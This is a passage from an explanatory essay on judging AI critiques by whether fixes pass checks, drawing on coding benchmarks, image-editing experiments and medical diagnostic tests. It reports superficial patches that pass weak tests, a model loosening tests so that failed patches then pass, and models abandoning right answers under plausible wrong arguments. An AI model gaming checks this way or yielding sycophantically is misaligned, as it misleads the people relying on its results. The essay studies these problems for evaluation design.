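If *g* is the share of fixes that are truly good and *e* is the chance that a bad fix passes, then

$$\text{share of passes that are bad} = \frac{(1-g)e}{g+(1-g)e}$$

The same check is therefore reliable for a reviser that usually succeeds but nearly useless for one that rarely does. Revisers tend to succeed rarely on hard problems, where people most want help from a critic.

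In Meta's results, security experts examined 44 patches that had survived fuzzing and judged only five correct. The comparison of internal values passed all five but also seven of the 39 bad ones, so *e* was about 18%. Seven of its 12 passes (58%) were wrong. If 80% of the patches had been good, the same comparison would have been wrong in only about 4% of its passes.

Retries make a bad fix more likely to pass. If a reviser never finds the fault but makes five attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one bad fix will pass 41% of the time. Meta saw more superficial patches when a model retried within the same conversation.

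Check errors also weaken a pass as evidence for the diagnosis. Let *a*₀ and *b*₀ be the chances that the fix truly works after a right and a wrong diagnosis. The chances of a pass, *a* and *b*, are then

$$a = a_0+(1-a_0)e, \qquad b = b_0+(1-b_0)e$$

In the earlier example, the reviser may change only what the critique tells it to change, *a*₀ = 0.95, *b*₀ = 0.05, and a pass on a perfect check multiplies the odds by 19. If the check passes 10% of bad fixes, *a* becomes 0.955 and *b* becomes 0.145. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 6.6, and raises a prior of 40% to 81% instead of 93%. However good the critic and reviser are, *b* can't fall below *e* = 0.1, so a pass on this check can't multiply the odds by more than 10.

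For the reviser that rewrites the whole function, with *a*₀ = 0.95 and *b*₀ = 0.90, the check error only lowers the multiplier from 1.06 to 1.05. The effect is small because this reviser produces few bad fixes for the check to miss, and a pass would provide almost no evidence even without the error.

This calculation assumes that a bad fix is equally likely to pass whatever the diagnosis was, but the crash repairs suggest that the diagnosis matters. A critic that mistakes the crash site for the cause will recommend a guard at that site, and this bad fix will pass a rerun of the crashing input. In such cases *b* is higher than the formula gives.

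### Better checks and their costs

Hiding the tests prevents a reviser from writing code to suit them, but a bad patch can still pass if the tests don't cover the behaviour it gets wrong. This happens in SWE-bench, which hides its tests. *Probe to Generate* (2026) altered the developers' fixes in SWE-bench Verified and found that for 77% of the tasks, at least one altered program passed all the existing regression tests. This figure measures how many tasks have tests that can miss errors, not how often models make those errors.

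Adding tests closes some of the gaps but can also cause valid fixes to be rejected. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests that Yu and colleagues first generated were tied so closely to the developers' fix that they would have rejected other valid fixes, and the team had to correct them. Loosening a strict test, in turn, risks letting wrong patches pass. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a model loosened tests even on tasks where two AI judges had found nothing too strict, and 29% of the patches that had failed only those tests then passed, presumably including some wrong ones.

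Newer benchmarks still have both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken, many because their tests are too strict. In 9.4% of all tasks, human reviewers judged the main problem to be tests that let incomplete fixes through. OpenAI's AI-assisted review put this figure at 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired some tasks and discarded others, leaving 642.

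Comparing a patched program with a properly repaired one can catch errors that nobody thought to test for. When Shen and colleagues dropped their comparison of outputs, the agents' average score rose by 8.1 percentage points. They reviewed the 18 Codex patches that only this comparison had rejected, and all 18 were bad. Even so, about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check left the cause of the fault partly in place. A larger problem is that someone who needs a repair doesn't yet have a repaired program to use for comparison. They can compare the patched program with the faulty one instead, but a correct patch is supposed to change some of the faulty program's behaviour.

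A machine-checked proof covers every possible input. Someone writes a formal statement of what the program must do, and a computer verifies a proof that the program always does it. The remaining risk is that the statement leaves something out. For example, the statement for a program meant to find the largest number in a list might require only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. A program that always returns infinity would satisfy that, so the statement must also require the result to be one of the numbers in the list.

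### What a perfect check leaves undecided

With a perfect check, *e* is 0 and a pass means the fault is gone, but the pass may still be very little evidence about the critique. Suppose the reviser writes the same new loop whether a critic blames the `>` sign, the start of the old loop or its end, and a computer proves that the new loop returns the largest number in any list. All three critics get full marks because the proof covers only the new program, so their claims about the old one are never checked.

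## Correct critiques whose fix fails

A patient with tuberculosis can take the usual drugs for weeks and get no better because the bacteria resist them. A doctor who judged the diagnosis by whether the drugs worked would wrongly reject it. The five reflux trials had similar false negatives, with about 22% of the patients who had reflux not improving on the acid-reducing drug.

Suppose a critique correctly points out that the range on line 3 of the example program stops one position early. The reviser may return the same program. It may misread the critique and end the range at `len(numbers) + 1`, which sends the loop past the end of the list and crashes the program. With a harder program, it may interpret the critique correctly but be unable to make the repair. In each case the revision fails its tests, so the critique gets no credit. If a correct critique leads to a working fix with probability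 *a*, a developer who keeps only critiques with working fixes discards a fraction 1 − *a* of the correct ones.

### Correct instructions for an image editor

Measuring that loss requires critiques that are known to be right before anyone tries the fix. Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGE*, produced such critiques for AI-generated images using GenEval, a benchmark whose prompts have simple requirements, such as four handbags, or a keyboard above a zebra. An object detector checks each image and lists the requirements the image fails, such as having two handbags instead of four. The team turned each failure into an instruction, in this case to add two handbags so that there are exactly four, and gave it to a separate image-editing model.

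The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 made 2,212 images, and 1,324 of them failed. Agarwal and colleagues kept the images and the editor fixed and varied only the instructions. Their baseline critic, an image-reading model called Qwen3-VL-8B, could also leave an image alone or refer it for review. A generic instruction quoted the original prompt and told the editor to make the image satisfy it. The team also trained a version of the Qwen critic on correct instructions for other prompts.

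| Source of the instructions | Failed images repaired, of 1,324 | Correct images spoiled, of 888 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic instruction | 246 (18.6%) | 63 |
| Baseline critic | 226 (17.1%) | 23 |
| Trained critic | 420 (31.7%) | 18 |
| Correct instructions | 512 (38.7%) | 0 |

Correct instructions repaired more than twice as many images as the baseline critic did, but they still failed on 812 images, or 61%. Scoring critiques by whether the fix worked would have rejected the correct instructions for all 812. The editor's most common failure, in 56% of the unrepaired images, was not adding an object the instruction asked for.

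The problem also occurred with a second editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, which repaired 522 images with the correct instructions and 231 with the baseline critic's. It persisted with a better generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which made only 644 faulty images. The first editor repaired just 209 of these (32%) with correct instructions, perhaps because the errors that a better generator still makes are harder to fix.

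The baseline critic triggered edits for only 698 of the failed images, and 32% of those edits worked, compared with 19% for a generic instruction that contains no diagnosis. The critic still repaired fewer images in total, so counting repairs alone would rank it below the generic instruction. Part of its higher success rate may come from which images it selected for editing.

The team also regenerated each image in a sample that included 374 failures, using the original prompt. Regenerating repaired 60 failures (16%), while editing with correct instructions repaired 138 (37%). The difference depended heavily on the kind of prompt.

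| What the prompt specified | Failures | Repaired by regeneration | Repaired by correct instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of one object relative to another | 106 | 3 | 37 |
| A colour for each of two objects | 99 | 6 | 19 |
| Two objects | 75 | 20 | 46 |
| Number of objects | 58 | 15 | 13 |
| Colour of one object | 30 | 12 | 19 |
| One object | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Correct instructions fixed position errors about twelve times as often as a fresh attempt did, but they fixed counting errors no more often. A critic that correctly diagnosed every counting error would therefore look no more useful than a fresh attempt.

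### What the image repairs imply about the diagnoses

These counts are enough for a rough estimate of how much one success or failure reveals about the baseline critic. Of its 698 edits to failed images, about 522 named the right kind of error and the right object, so the prior is about 75%. The success rate of correct instructions gives *a* = 38.7%. Nobody measured *b*, the success rate of wrong diagnoses. Assume for now that they do as well as the generic instruction, so *b* = 18.6%. The odds that the diagnosis was right, after a success and after a failure, are then

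$$\frac{522}{176}\times\frac{0.387}{0.186}\approx 6.2, \qquad \frac{522}{176}\times\frac{0.613}{0.814}\approx 2.2$$

The probability that a critique's diagnosis is right rises from 75% to about 86% if the fix works and falls to about 69% if it fails. Most of the critiques that a developer would discard because the fix failed were therefore probably right.

The assumption about *b* is probably too generous to wrong diagnoses. The generic instruction contains nothing false, whereas a wrong instruction can lead the editor to make the wrong change. When the detector found too few objects, the baseline critic asked the editor to remove objects 84 times and to add them only 33 times, though the detector may have undercounted in some of these images. The table shows what happens if wrong instructions do worse than the generic one.

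| Success rate of wrong diagnoses (*b*) | Success multiplies the odds by | Probability of a right diagnosis after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.6%, as for the generic instruction | 2.1 | 86% | 69% |
| 10% | 3.9 | 92% | 67% |
| 5% | 7.7 | 96% | 66% |
| 0% | no limit | 100% | 65% |

A lower *b* makes a successful edit much stronger evidence that the critic was right, but it barely changes how much a failed edit counts against the critic. Even if wrong instructions never worked, there would still be a 65% chance that the critic was right after a failed edit, because correct instructions fail so often.

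The critic's 226 repairs provide a crude check. If its right diagnoses succeeded 38.7% of the time, they account for about 202 repairs, and the other 24 came from 176 wrong diagnoses. That puts *b* at about 14% and the probability that a diagnosis was right, given a successful repair, at about 89%. But *a* may be different for this critic's edits than for the full set of failures, because the critic sent 58% of the position failures for review and could name only one error per image, though some images had two.

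All these figures also depend on one detector, which flagged the failed images, supplied the correct instructions and scored the edits. Agarwal and colleagues had a person recheck 40 repairs from each of three sources, without telling them which source each repair came from. The person confirmed 80% of the baseline critic's repairs, 60% of the trained critic's and 70% of those from correct instructions. Applying these rates and subtracting spoiled images leaves about 158, 234 and 358 net corrections, in that order. The ranking stays the same, but the trained critic's lead over the baseline shrinks from 9.0 percentage points of all images to 3.4.

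The recheck would lower *a* to about 27%, but it can't correct the likelihood ratio, because nobody rechecked the generic instruction's repairs. Nobody rechecked the edits that the detector had rejected either, and some of those may have been good. When the team rescored the images with judges from another benchmark, the lead of correct instructions over the trained critic fell from 4.9 points to 0.4. Some of the "correct" instructions were probably correct only by this detector's standards.

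### Revisers that resist good feedback

An image editor may be unable to draw four handbags. With language models, it is harder to tell whether a model lacks the ability to fix a mistake or failed to take in the advice. *Feedback Friction*, mentioned earlier for masking answers, was designed to study this. A model got up to ten attempts at each problem. After each failure, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer and all the earlier attempts, explained what was wrong. *Feedback Friction* compares the results with the target accuracy a model would reach if it used all the valid feedback.

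Every model stalled below its target, usually after improving quickly for two to four rounds. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the best models remained 15 to 25 points short. OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 had never fixed by cause. Across four sets of questions, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of these errors to resistance and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

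"Resistance" may be too strong a word. The category covers any failure to make proper use of clear feedback, so it includes cases where a model tried to follow the advice but couldn't do the algebra. The 100% on AIME also covers only a few problems, since that year's competition had 30.

The researchers did not find out why some errors persisted. They could not predict which ones would persist from the model's confidence in its first answer, the number of steps in the problem, or the popularity of its subject, and different models kept failing on different questions. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. Drawing 25 new answers and removing those already known to be wrong reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

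Newer models seem more receptive to feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers to 500 difficult requests, such as swapping a cause with its effect. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of them with feedback and 86.3% without. The two results are compatible because the planted errors were in otherwise sound answers, whereas the models in the earlier experiment were struggling with their own mistakes.

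The same experiment shows that a poor check can miss a good fix. In 205 cases, Gemini corrected the error only when it had the feedback. A stronger judge model then compared the revisions made with and without feedback, and preferred the corrected one in 54.6% of these cases. A critic scored by that judge would lose credit for almost half of the fixes that depended on its feedback.

Whether a reviser acts on a critique also depends on how the critique reaches it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 4,181 olympiad problems to two teams of copies of one model. In the first team, a reviewer sent comments to a separate solver. In the second, three peers discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. When a critique was useful, the first team changed its answer 33.6% of the time and the second 93.5%. But 86% of the reviewer's warnings in the first team pointed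 to real errors, compared with 64% of the peers' warnings in the second, so ranking the critics by repairs would have put the less accurate one first.

When the solver had to acknowledge each critique, the share of useful critiques that changed its answer fell to 17.5%, apparently because it could acknowledge a critique and still keep its answer.

### Choosing what to reject and getting it repaired

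A reviewer decides which answers to reject and writes feedback that may help the solver repair them. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tried to separate these two contributions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems once each and got 52 right. Three reviewers then examined these same solutions, and Gemini had one chance to revise each solution that a reviewer rejected.

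The first reviewer was Gemini itself, and the second was gpt-oss-20b, from a different model family. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, could solve almost none of the problems. It rejected only two answers, and neither changed.

| What happened after a rejection | Gemini reviewing itself | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong answer became another wrong answer | 23 | 12 |
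| Wrong answer stayed the same | 9 | 3 |
| Right answer became wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Right answer stayed the same | 15 | 1 |
| All rejections | 59 | 28 |

Gemini caught 85% of its own wrong answers, while gpt-oss-20b caught only 56% of them. But Gemini also rejected 18 of its 52 right answers, and gpt-oss-20b rejected one. Accuracy rose from 52% to 58% with self-review and to 64% with review by gpt-oss-20b. Only the second gain was statistically significant, and the difference between the two reviewers was not.

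Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's capability affects which answers it rejects much more clearly than it affects how well the solver repairs them. The effect on rejection is well supported, though with only three reviewers, it could be due to a reviewer coming from a different model family rather than to its capability. The comparison of repairs rests on small numbers. When Gemini changed a wrong answer, it reached the right one in 9 of 32 cases after its own critique and in 12 of 24 after one from gpt-oss-20b. That difference could be chance, but it is hardly evidence that the two models' critiques were equally helpful.

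A critic can also reject a wrong answer without correctly diagnosing the error. Tanveer did not grade the stated reasons, so the share of failed repairs that followed a correct diagnosis is unknown. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) have a similar problem in *Detection Without Correction*. They found that when models changed an answer during debate or self-review, the new answer was wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the problems. But they counted every changed answer as a detected error, and a model can also change an answer by chance.

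### Critiques of answers that were already right

When a critic reports an error in a right answer, a reviser that acts on the critique will probably do harm. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini kept 15 of the 18 right answers that it had rejected as a reviewer. If it had changed all 18 and repaired nothing more, its accuracy would have fallen to 43%, below the 52% it had without review. Reluctance to revise wastes good critiques, but it also protects right answers from bad ones. Yang and colleagues' two teams show the same tradeoff. The team that ignored most of the useful critiques kept 92% of the right answers its reviewer wrongly criticised, while the more responsive team kept 71%.

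A plausible argument for a wrong answer can lead a model to abandon a right one. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and then showed them a coherent argument for a wrong option. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers. GPT-5.1, with its extended reasoning switched off, abandoned 23.4%. The rate depended far more on which model read the argument than on which model wrote it.

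Models sometimes abandon a right answer when told only that it is wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that, after such a message, abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Results for recent general models vary. In *SIRIS* (2026), a test of whether models can tell when errors in a simulation matter, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices on review and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

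Training revisers to resist unfounded objections can also make them resist valid corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained small models to keep right answers when a user objected without giving evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, this reduced a Llama model's unjustified changes by 32.9 percentage points. But the model also became less likely to correct wrong answers when given real evidence, by about 50 points. Training on both goals together reduced the conflict but did not remove it.

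Whether review helps overall depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Let *f* be that share, *r* the share of wrong answers that review corrects, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = fr-(1-f)d, \qquad \text{so review helps only if } f>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

In self-review, Gemini repaired 9 of its 48 wrong answers (*r*) and gave up 3 of its 52 right ones (*d*). At those rates, review helps if more than about 24% of the answers are wrong, and 48% were. If Gemini had given up 18 right answers instead of 3 and repaired no more wrong ones, the threshold would have been 65% and review would have done harm.

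*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule and tests it on AI agents in the middle of a task. The critic predicted failure accurately but offered no diagnosis. It either warned the agent or undid the agent's last step. One agent's success rate on research questions fell from 64% to 38%. Another agent failed about 89% of simulated household tasks in a pilot, above the estimated threshold of 82%, and its success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points in the full test.

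The harm largely disappears when models are told in advance which of their answers are right. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models that received this information kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers. But an overseer who needs a critic because there is no answer key can't provide that information.

### The right step with a wrong correction

In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a critic hasn't shown that it understands a mistake if it finds the step that human experts marked as the first error but corrects it wrongly. The team, which also wrote *RealCritic*, used ProcessBench to evaluate SCRIT, its method of training critics on their own output. ProcessBench is a set of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. Normally a critic only has to find that step, but Tang and colleagues also required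 a correction that leads to the right answer.

Some critics found the marked step without understanding the error. In a problem about handshakes, the critic correctly blamed the second step but misunderstood the mathematics and got 22 handshakes instead of 12. A critic can also pick the right step by luck, especially in a short solution. Requiring a working correction removes some of these lucky guesses.

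The case against the requirement is that correcting a solution takes more than understanding its error. The critic also has to finish the problem, and it can make a mistake at any later step. The teacher model described earlier, for instance, could list real errors even on problems where it almost never reached the right answer. A wrong correction is stronger evidence against a critique here than in the image experiment, because the critic writes the correction itself instead of leaving it to a separate editor. But the handshake example is convincing mainly because the critic's explanation shows the misunderstanding, since the number 22 alone could have come from an arithmetic mistake.

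Tang and colleagues also relaxed the test by accepting critiques that place the error one step before or after the marked step, because where an error begins is often debatable. This seems reasonable, but a critique with a slightly wrong location can then pass partly because its correction works.

Neither change tests whether the explanation is correct. Two critics might review the program that should return the largest number. One correctly says that the range on line 3 stops too early, but writes `len(numbers) + 1` in its correction, and the program crashes. The other blames line 3 for starting at the second number, which is harmless, and replaces the range with `range(len(numbers))`, which works. Under the stricter rule, only the second critic passes, even though its explanation is false.

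## Experiments that test the diagnosis itself

Chronic back pain can come from the discs, the muscles or the facet joints, which are the small paired joints that connect each vertebra to the next. Scans and physical examinations rarely show which is responsible, so doctors often test a suspected joint with a nerve block. They inject a local anaesthetic into the joint, or onto the nerves that serve it, and ask whether the pain goes away. The injection tests the diagnosis without repairing anything, before doctors try a more lasting treatment such as denervation, which destroys the nerves with heat.

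### Nerve blocks with controls

Pain relief after one anaesthetic injection (a block) is weak evidence of where the pain comes from. Van Oosterwyck, Vander Cruyssen and colleagues (2024), in *Lumbar Facet Joint Disease*, put the false-positive rate of a single block at 25% to 40%. They attribute the errors to placebo effects, excessive doses, and anaesthetic that spreads to neighbouring structures. Jung, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Psoas Compartment Block Versus Medial Branch Block for Low Back Pain*, cite a study of 500 patients that found a rate of 49.8%.

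In *Diagnostic Value of Lumbar Facet Joint Injection*, Schütz, Cakir and colleagues (2011) gave 60 patients with chronic low back pain three procedures each, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. The doctor injected anaesthetic into the joints in one procedure and salt water in another. The third was a sham, in which the doctor placed a needle beside the joint and injected nothing. The patients did not know which procedure they were getting, and the team used all six possible orders equally often. A patient counted as a responder if the pain fell by at least 2 points on a 10-point scale.

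Half an hour after the anaesthetic, about 45% of the patients had responded. But Schütz and colleagues counted only 16.5% as true responders, meaning patients who got at least 2 points more relief from the anaesthetic than from salt water and no relief from the sham. An hour after the injections, pain had fallen by an average of 1.4 points with anaesthetic and 1.2 with salt water.

These controls have weaknesses too. Each patient had each procedure only once, so ordinary ups and downs in pain will have put some patients in the wrong group. Manchikanti, Singh and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Role of Thoracic Medial Branch Blocks* that salt water may also have real effects on a joint. Schütz and colleagues found about as many true responders after six to eight hours as in the first hour, although the anaesthetic should last only three or four, so something other than the drug was probably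 helping some of them.

Doctors can test a diagnosis by how long pain relief lasts. Manchikanti and colleagues first injected lidocaine, a short-acting anaesthetic. If the pain fell by at least 80% for two hours or more, and the patient could make movements that used to hurt, they injected the longer-acting bupivacaine three or four weeks later. They accepted the diagnosis only if the bupivacaine relieved the pain for longer than the lidocaine had.

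*Medial Branch Blocks for Diagnosis of Facet Joint Pain Etiology* (Lawson, Nolet and colleagues, 2020) reports how well such pairs of injections agree with placebo-controlled blocks in the neck. The last two columns are calculated from the numbers in that paper.

| What counts as a positive result | Sensitivity | Specificity | A positive result multiplies the odds by | A 40% prior after a positive result |
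|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief both times, of any length | 100% | 65% | 2.9 | 66% |
| Relief both times, of the right length for each drug | 54% | 88% | 4.5 | 75% |

Patients who expect relief may well report it, but if they don't know which drug they received, expectation gives them no reason to report longer relief from bupivacaine. A wrong diagnosis is therefore less likely to be confirmed by chance than if the test required only relief. However, the stricter rule misses 46% of the patients who have joint pain. It also doesn't prevent errors caused by leaks, because anaesthetic that reaches a neighbouring structure numbs it for just as long. When Schütz and colleagues injected a visible fluid into eight other patients, it leaked out of the joint in four of them, even though the needle was in the right place.

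Better testing does not always lead to better treatment. Van Oosterwyck and colleagues describe a trial in which 151 patients had zero, one or two diagnostic blocks before denervation. Of the patients who had no block, 33% had a successful outcome, compared with 16% of those who had one and 22% of those who had two, presumably because the blocks excluded some patients whom denervation would have helped.

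### Giving and withdrawing a treatment

With slower drugs, doctors can still run repeated tests on one person by alternating periods with and without the treatment, which is called a single-patient or n-of-1 trial. Glasziou and colleagues describe a "steroid sandwich" that some doctors use to test for polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease that causes pain and stiffness around the shoulders and hips. The patient keeps a symptom diary while taking vitamin C for a week, the steroid prednisone for a week, and vitamin C again for a week, in tablets that look as alike as possible. If the symptoms fade in the second week and return in the third, spontaneous recovery is an unlikely explanation. But steroids relieve many inflammatory diseases, so the patient could still have a different one.

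Stopping and restarting a drug can also test whether it does harm. One patient thought theophylline, an asthma drug, was making their asthma worse, and a trial with three periods on theophylline and three on a placebo confirmed it. If a drug has no effect and six such periods are in random order, the three drug periods will be the three worst in only one trial in 20.

Doctors can sometimes compare treatment with no treatment on the same patient at the same time. To test vitamin E for yellow nail syndrome, doctors put it on some of a patient's fingernails and left the others untreated. Experiments on critiques can use the same design by copying a failed answer and giving each copy a different critique, so that nothing carries over from one revision to the next.

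### A protocol for critiques

Suppose a critic correctly says that the range on line 3 of the running example ends too early, and suggests the right range. The table lists what to give the reviser with each copy of the failed program, and what you can learn by comparing each condition with the full critique.

| Condition | Example | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | "Revise this program." | Whether the critique helps at all |
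| Sham critique | "Check the edge cases carefully." | Whether its content helps |
| Critique from another task | A complaint about leap years in a calendar program | Whether it has to be about this program |
| Diagnosis without remedy | "Line 3 ends the loop one position early." | Whether the remedy adds anything |
| Remedy with a false diagnosis | "Line 4 mishandles ties. Use `range(1, len(numbers))` on line 3." | Whether the true diagnosis adds anything |
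| Full critique | "Line 3 ends the loop one position early. Use `range(1, len(numbers))`." | |

The reviser, the instructions, the number of attempts and the check must stay the same. The apparent source of the critique must also stay the same, because it can affect how models respond. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that presented identical wrong claims either as a model's own thoughts or as messages from users, tools or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims differed by 23 to 93 percentage points.

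A sham critique, like İşcan's placebo bullets, is usually vaguer than a real one. A critique from another task is as detailed and confident as a real one, but it can do harm. A reviser that acts on the complaint about leap years may break a program that has no dates in it, and the full critique will then look better than it is. Comparing the results with those from the condition without a critique would reveal this problem.

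The borrowed critique should also come from a task that has little in common with the one under test. In *Feedback That Backfires*, the borrowed failure was another variation on the same correct command. It therefore shared most of its text with the action the researchers were measuring, which made the placebo resemble the real treatment.

If the remedy works equally well with a false diagnosis, the full critique's success is little evidence that its diagnosis is right. If the diagnosis alone beats the sham, it contains something the reviser can use. *BenchTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that reflect on their own failures, offers some evidence that the explanation matters. Agents that noticed a failure, found the right step and diagnosed it correctly were significantly better at avoiding the failure later. Finding the right step alone was associated with worse avoidance. These correlations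 may partly arise because models that diagnose failures better are also better at the tasks.

The condition with a false diagnosis requires knowing that the diagnosis is false, which is easiest with planted bugs. Even then, these comparisons measure how a critique affects the reviser. A false diagnosis can help by drawing attention to the right part of a program, so testing whether a diagnosis is true requires a different experiment.

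### Changing only what the diagnosis names

The simplest such experiment is to skip the reviser, make only the change that the diagnosis calls for, and run the program again. In the earlier example, changing `>` to `>=` on line 4 leaves the error in place, while changing only the range on line 3 makes the program return 9 for the list 3, 5, 9.

Withdrawing a change can also test the diagnosis. In the running example, the reviser changed the sign, as the critic asked, but also rewrote the loop. Putting `>` back into the revised program makes no difference, so changing the sign did not produce the fix. Making the new loop skip the last number brings the error back.

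A shallow diagnosis can pass both tests. In the mruby bug described earlier, adding a guard at the crash site stops the reported crash and removing it brings the crash back, but the real fault is a wrong number in the compiler. A more demanding test is to predict, before running the program, which other inputs will fail. The table compares three diagnoses of the program that returns the largest number.

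| List | What the program does | Prediction if the loop ends early | Prediction if the loop misses the first number | Prediction if ties cause the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 9 | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| 7, 2, 4 | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| 4, 9, 9, 2 | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| 2, 8 | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |

Only the first diagnosis predicts all four results. Someone guessing at random would get all four right one time in 16. As with the duration of pain relief, a false diagnosis would have to match the whole pattern by accident to pass the test. The choice of lists matters more than how many there are. Testing a hundred lists that each have a single largest number in the middle wouldn't help distinguish the three diagnoses, because all three predict that the program will work on them.

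Proofs are harder to test this way because correcting one step usually changes the steps that depend on it. Someone has to update those steps without improving anything else.

### Measuring the effect of a critique

For one failed task, the effect of a critique's content is the success rate with the critique minus the success rate with the sham. If the reviser makes *m* revisions of task *i* in each condition, the estimate is

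$$\hat{d}_i = \frac{\text{passes with the critique}}{m} - \frac{\text{passes with the sham}}{m}$$

The average of these differences over many tasks estimates how much a critic helps in general.

Suppose a developer has 100 failed programs, each with its own critique, and makes one revision of each program with the critique and one with a sham. These counts are invented:

| | Passes with the sham | Fails with the sham |
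|---|---|---|
| **Passes with the critique** | 40 | 22 |
| **Fails with the critique** | 8 | 30 |

The pass rates are 62% with the critique and 48% with the sham, a difference of 14 percentage points. To judge whether this could be chance, McNemar's test sets aside the 70 programs with the same result in both conditions. If the content of the critiques made no difference, each of the other 30 would be equally likely to favour the critique or the sham. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 8, in either direction, would then occur about 1.6% of the time. For larger counts, it is easier to use the approximation

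$$\chi^2 = \frac{(22-8)^2}{22+8} \approx 6.5$$

which here corresponds to a probability of about 1.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 4 to 24 points, so the critiques probably help, but it is unclear how much.

*HPFA* (2026) applies this test to 500 mathematics problems that a model answered before and after a round of guided reflection. 61 answers went from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong. If the model had only redrawn its answers, both changes should be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time, so the result is evidence of a real gain. But a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of that gain unguided reflection would have produced.

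Running many revisions with one critique does not make up for a missing baseline. These counts, also invented, show why:

| Task | Passes with the critique | Passes with the sham | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0 points |
| B | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | +30 points |

Without the sham results, task A's critique looks three times as good as task B's, with pass rates of about 90% and 30%, though only task B's critique helped. Another 1,000 revisions of task A with its critique would measure its pass rate more precisely, but wouldn't show how many revisions would pass without it. Each task needs its own baseline, so about half of the revisions should use the sham. Subtracting the average baseline for the two tasks, 45%, would give task A a gain of 45 points and task B a loss of 15.

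Estimates for single tasks are also very noisy. With five revisions in each condition and pass rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between conditions is about 32 percentage points. A developer judging a critic overall usually learns more from adding tasks than from adding revisions of the same tasks, because tasks differ in how much a critique can help. Even a large difference doesn't show that the diagnosis is right, just as relief from aspirin doesn't show what caused a headache.

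### Interventions on failed agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as opening web pages and running code. When a run fails, developers want to know which step was to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. They define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if the run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*^(*i*,*t*) be the same run after a correction to what agent *i* did at step *t*. The error is decisive if

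$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z\left(\tau^{(i,t)}\right)=0$$

If there are several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. Their definition also allows later actions to be corrected. Taken literally, it could count a harmless early mistake as decisive, because an agent that does everything right from then on will succeed.

Three experts judged what the corrections would have done by reading the logs, but nobody carried the corrections out. The reading took 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their annotations. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. In nine, the agents had tried several approaches, each of which could have gone wrong in its own way.

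DoVer tests each hypothesis about a failure by intervening. A model guesses which step caused the failure and edits the instructions or the plan at that step. The agents then run three times from that point. The hypothesis counts as validated if at least two runs succeed. If fewer succeed, an AI judge checks whether the agents carried out the edit. The hypothesis counts as refuted if they did so in at least two runs but made little or no progress, and the result is inconclusive if they carried out the edit in fewer than two.

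Of 234 hypotheses about web research and similar tasks, DoVer validated 49 (21%), partly validated 16 and refuted 46 (20%). The other 123 (53%) were inconclusive. Including this category is better than counting every failed fix as a wrong diagnosis. In one case, the edit told an agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer could repair this case and two others.

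The main weakness is that the reported results include no reruns without an edit. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) added this control. Its agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

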